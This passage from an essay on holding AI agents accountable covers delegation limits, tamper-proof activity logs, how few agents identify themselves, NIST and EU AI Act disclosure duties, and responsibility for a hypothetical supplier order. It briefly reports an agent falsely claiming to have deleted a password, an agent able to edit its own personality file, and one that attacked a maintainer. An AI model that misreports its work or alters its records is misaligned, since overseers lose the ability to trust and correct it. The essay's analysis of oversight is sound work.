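They would rely mainly on rules about resources, such as which files or accounts an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce these without interpreting anything. Such rules are less useful for messages. With access to Ana's mailbox, the agent can ask about Tuesday's delivery or promise to buy 500 panels. To tell these apart, the company would have to send orders through a form with a quantity field, or have something read each email and judge whether it contains a promise.

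The link between the two agents is also the least developed part of the chain. In South and colleagues' version, the second agent restates, in a structured form, the limits it has received, and the user or the first agent approves them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension for representing and checking chains of delegation. But *AI Identity* (2026) reports that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person is there to consent and permission passes only once, and it finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along a longer chain trace the permission back to the original person. Two companies that agreed on a format could build the oak chain themselves, but Ana couldn't expect it to work with every supplier.

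### Activity logs

A log records what an agent did. A useful entry for the oak email would include the time, the agent's identity, the instruction and data it used, the text it sent and any approval. The software around the model should write the entry, because an agent's own report may be false. Ash, the agent in Shapira and colleagues' study, reported deleting a password that was still in the mailbox.

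With a log like this, Ana's company could distinguish the three versions of the oak email. The log would link the approved draft to Ana's approval, the email sent under a standing instruction to her January rule, and the unprompted email only to her general request about deliveries. It would also show that the shortage came from the stock list. It couldn't show whether Ana had read a draft before approving it, although approval two seconds after she opened it would strongly suggest she hadn't.

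Logs often can't identify who is responsible for a message because agents use people's accounts. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, warns that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, audit logs can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. If Ana's agent used her password, the log would record that she sent the promise, even if she was asleep at the time. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

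The log also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. In the VentureBeat contributor article *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), software executive Jai Dargan recommends a record that allows additions but no edits and that the agent can't reach. Otherwise an agent might change the record, just as the one in the matplotlib case could edit its own personality file.

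The supplier may need a court order to see the company's log, but it can keep its own copy of the signed order and permissions. If the company later changed them, the signatures would no longer match.

### How many agents identify themselves

Very few agents seem to offer verified identification. According to Stojan, the security company Arkose Labs found in its report for the third quarter of 2026 that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose itself decided which sessions were legitimate, and it benefits if companies worry about this because it sells protection against bots. The 97.7% presumably includes sessions in which an agent honestly identified itself in an unsigned note.

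For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an independent study, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025 and asked the developers for corrections.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented disclosure by default | 21 |
| Publishes stable user-agent strings and internet addresses for checking | 7 |
| Explicitly presents its traffic like that of a person's browser | 6 |
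| Supports watermarks in generated media | 3 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the exception in the last row. A website can check each request against OpenAI's public key. This confirms that ChatGPT Agent sent the request, but doesn't identify the user or show what she asked for.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI even though this isn't documented. Only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments from developers, and the information is now almost a year old. The index counts products while Arkose counts sessions, so their figures can't directly confirm each other. Both suggest that verified identification is rare, at least on the web, but neither is a survey of email.

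Staufer and colleagues also found that business platforms generally leave disclosure to the companies that deploy the agents. Ana's company might therefore assume its software vendor had added a footer, while the vendor assumed adding one was the company's job.

The figures on logs are less reliable. Stojan cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a person's identity and 68% couldn't reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs. The note combines vendor-sponsored surveys, and its publisher describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

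### Standards and disclosure duties

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, and it is still at an early stage. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's AI centre planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors to inform future standards, research and possible guidance. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

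In a related project on identity, NIST released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. The project would look at ways to trace a logged action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

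NIST published a blog post on common mistakes in August and a follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. In the August post, NIST also announced plans for an online resource hub and further publications. None of this requires Ana's company to identify its agent. The US government doesn't have a unified system for identifying agents across its own agencies, as the official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

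Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

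The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since changed several of the Act's deadlines. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment would have given generative systems already on the market more time to mark their output, but it didn't seek to delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Companies relying on a later date for marking would need to check the amended text.

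An agent that emails a supplier plausibly interacts with a person directly, so under Article 50 the supplier should learn that the email comes from an AI. But Chan and colleagues point out that people can know they are dealing with an AI without knowing which one. Article 50 also doesn't require the email to name the person who authorised the order.

The rule on public-interest text is more closely connected to accountability, because a publisher doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote the text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

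### Allocating responsibility by promises

Signatures show who authorised an order, but not how to divide responsibility if it goes wrong. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes dividing it according to what each party promised. It uses Promise Theory, in which people, companies and programs all count as agents and each can make promises only about its own behaviour. A promise here is any signal of what to expect, so a door handle counts as promising to open a door.

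Burgess adds the "Downstream Principle", which makes whoever receives something responsible for choosing to accept and use it. For the oak email, the model provider is responsible for accepting the request and answering it. The agent software is responsible for acting on the model's suggestion to buy 500 panels, because it could have rejected the suggestion. The agent's owner, probably Ana's company, is ultimately responsible for the agent.

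The idea is most useful if the parties state their promises beforehand. Suppose the developer promises that the agent will ask for approval of any order above 100 panels. Ana's company promises to keep that setting on and to honour signed orders up to the limit, and the supplier promises to phone about anything larger. If an order for 500 panels goes out without approval, the developer is responsible if the approval step failed, and the company is responsible if it switched the step off. If the supplier then turns away another buyer without phoning, the supplier shares responsibility for its own loss.

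Without explicit promises, the Downstream Principle works badly for outsiders. Taken literally, it makes the supplier responsible for trusting the order, because the supplier is downstream of the email. Burgess says that a receiver can protect itself by accepting several offers in case one fails. A computer can easily do this by asking another server, but the supplier can't sell the same panels to two buyers. And Shambaugh hadn't accepted anything when the agent attacked him. Burgess also says that the agent is responsible for cleaning up harm to third parties, but this doesn't seem to follow from the principle.

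Burgess also expects that society may eventually treat advanced agents as responsible individuals. Like electronic personhood, this wouldn't by itself get the supplier paid.

### Anonymity

If every agent carried an ID, people might lose privacy they have good reasons to want. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview she is keeping from her employer. If several services could link her agent's activities, they might work out her condition and her job search. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could force firms to reveal who uses an agent, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular users. In South and colleagues' design, the identity provider could also track where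 each agent logs in.

Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, replies that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who granted it. An airline has to know that the agent can pay for the flight, but not why the passenger is travelling. South and colleagues mention that an agent can limit what others learn by using a different pseudonym with each service, or by presenting a credential that reveals only the facts a service needs. For the oak order, the credential could prove that the furniture company had authorised purchases of up to 100 panels, without naming Ana. The supplier wouldn't need her name, because it wants the company to pay.

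The reply is less convincing when a private person's agent publishes accusations under a pseudonym. The victim may need a name to sue, so somebody has to keep a record that links the pseudonym to the operator. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see such information, but a record that a court can open can also leak or be obtained by a repressive government. This risk is a good reason not to require IDs for all speech by agents, but a much weaker reason to let companies place unsigned orders.

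### Logs nobody reads

A company that keeps a detailed log may feel in control even if nobody reads it. If Ana's agent sends 300 emails a day, nobody will read the record of each one, and the false promise may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

But a log can still be useful even if nobody reads it every day, because the company can consult it when a supplier calls. Software can also compare each order with the agent's permission and alert someone if the order exceeds the limit. This could catch the order for 500 panels, but not an order for 40 based on a false stock list. The company would also have to make someone responsible for answering the alerts and give that person authority to stop the agent.

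Some companies may not have a useful log to consult. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit.

### Approval that only creates someone to blame

Requiring a person to approve each message puts her name in the log, which is meant to make her accountable for it. But NIST warns that users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" out of habit, which undermines that accountability. It compares this to attacks in which criminals keep sending login requests to someone's phone until she accepts one without thinking. NIST's argument rests partly on this analogy, but it fits Anthropic's finding that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often.

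If Ana has half an hour to check 300 emails, she has six seconds for each, and her approval shows little more than that she clicked a button. The company could still use that click to make her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

Supporters of human approval can reply that the problem is how often the system asks. South and colleagues suggest letting fixed rules handle routine actions and asking a person only when the rules neither allow nor forbid an action. The ordering agent could buy up to 40 panels without asking, and Ana would review only larger orders and messages to new suppliers. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of planned actions in advance. Both approaches reduce the number of requests, though someone still has to decide which actions are risky enough to need approval.

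Besides Ana's name, the company would need to record what she saw, how long she had to check it, whether she could refuse, and who set the agent's limits and her workload. If the order for 500 panels was clearly displayed and she had time to check it, it is fair to ask her why she approved it. If she had six seconds, the question should go to the manager who gave her 300 emails to approve.
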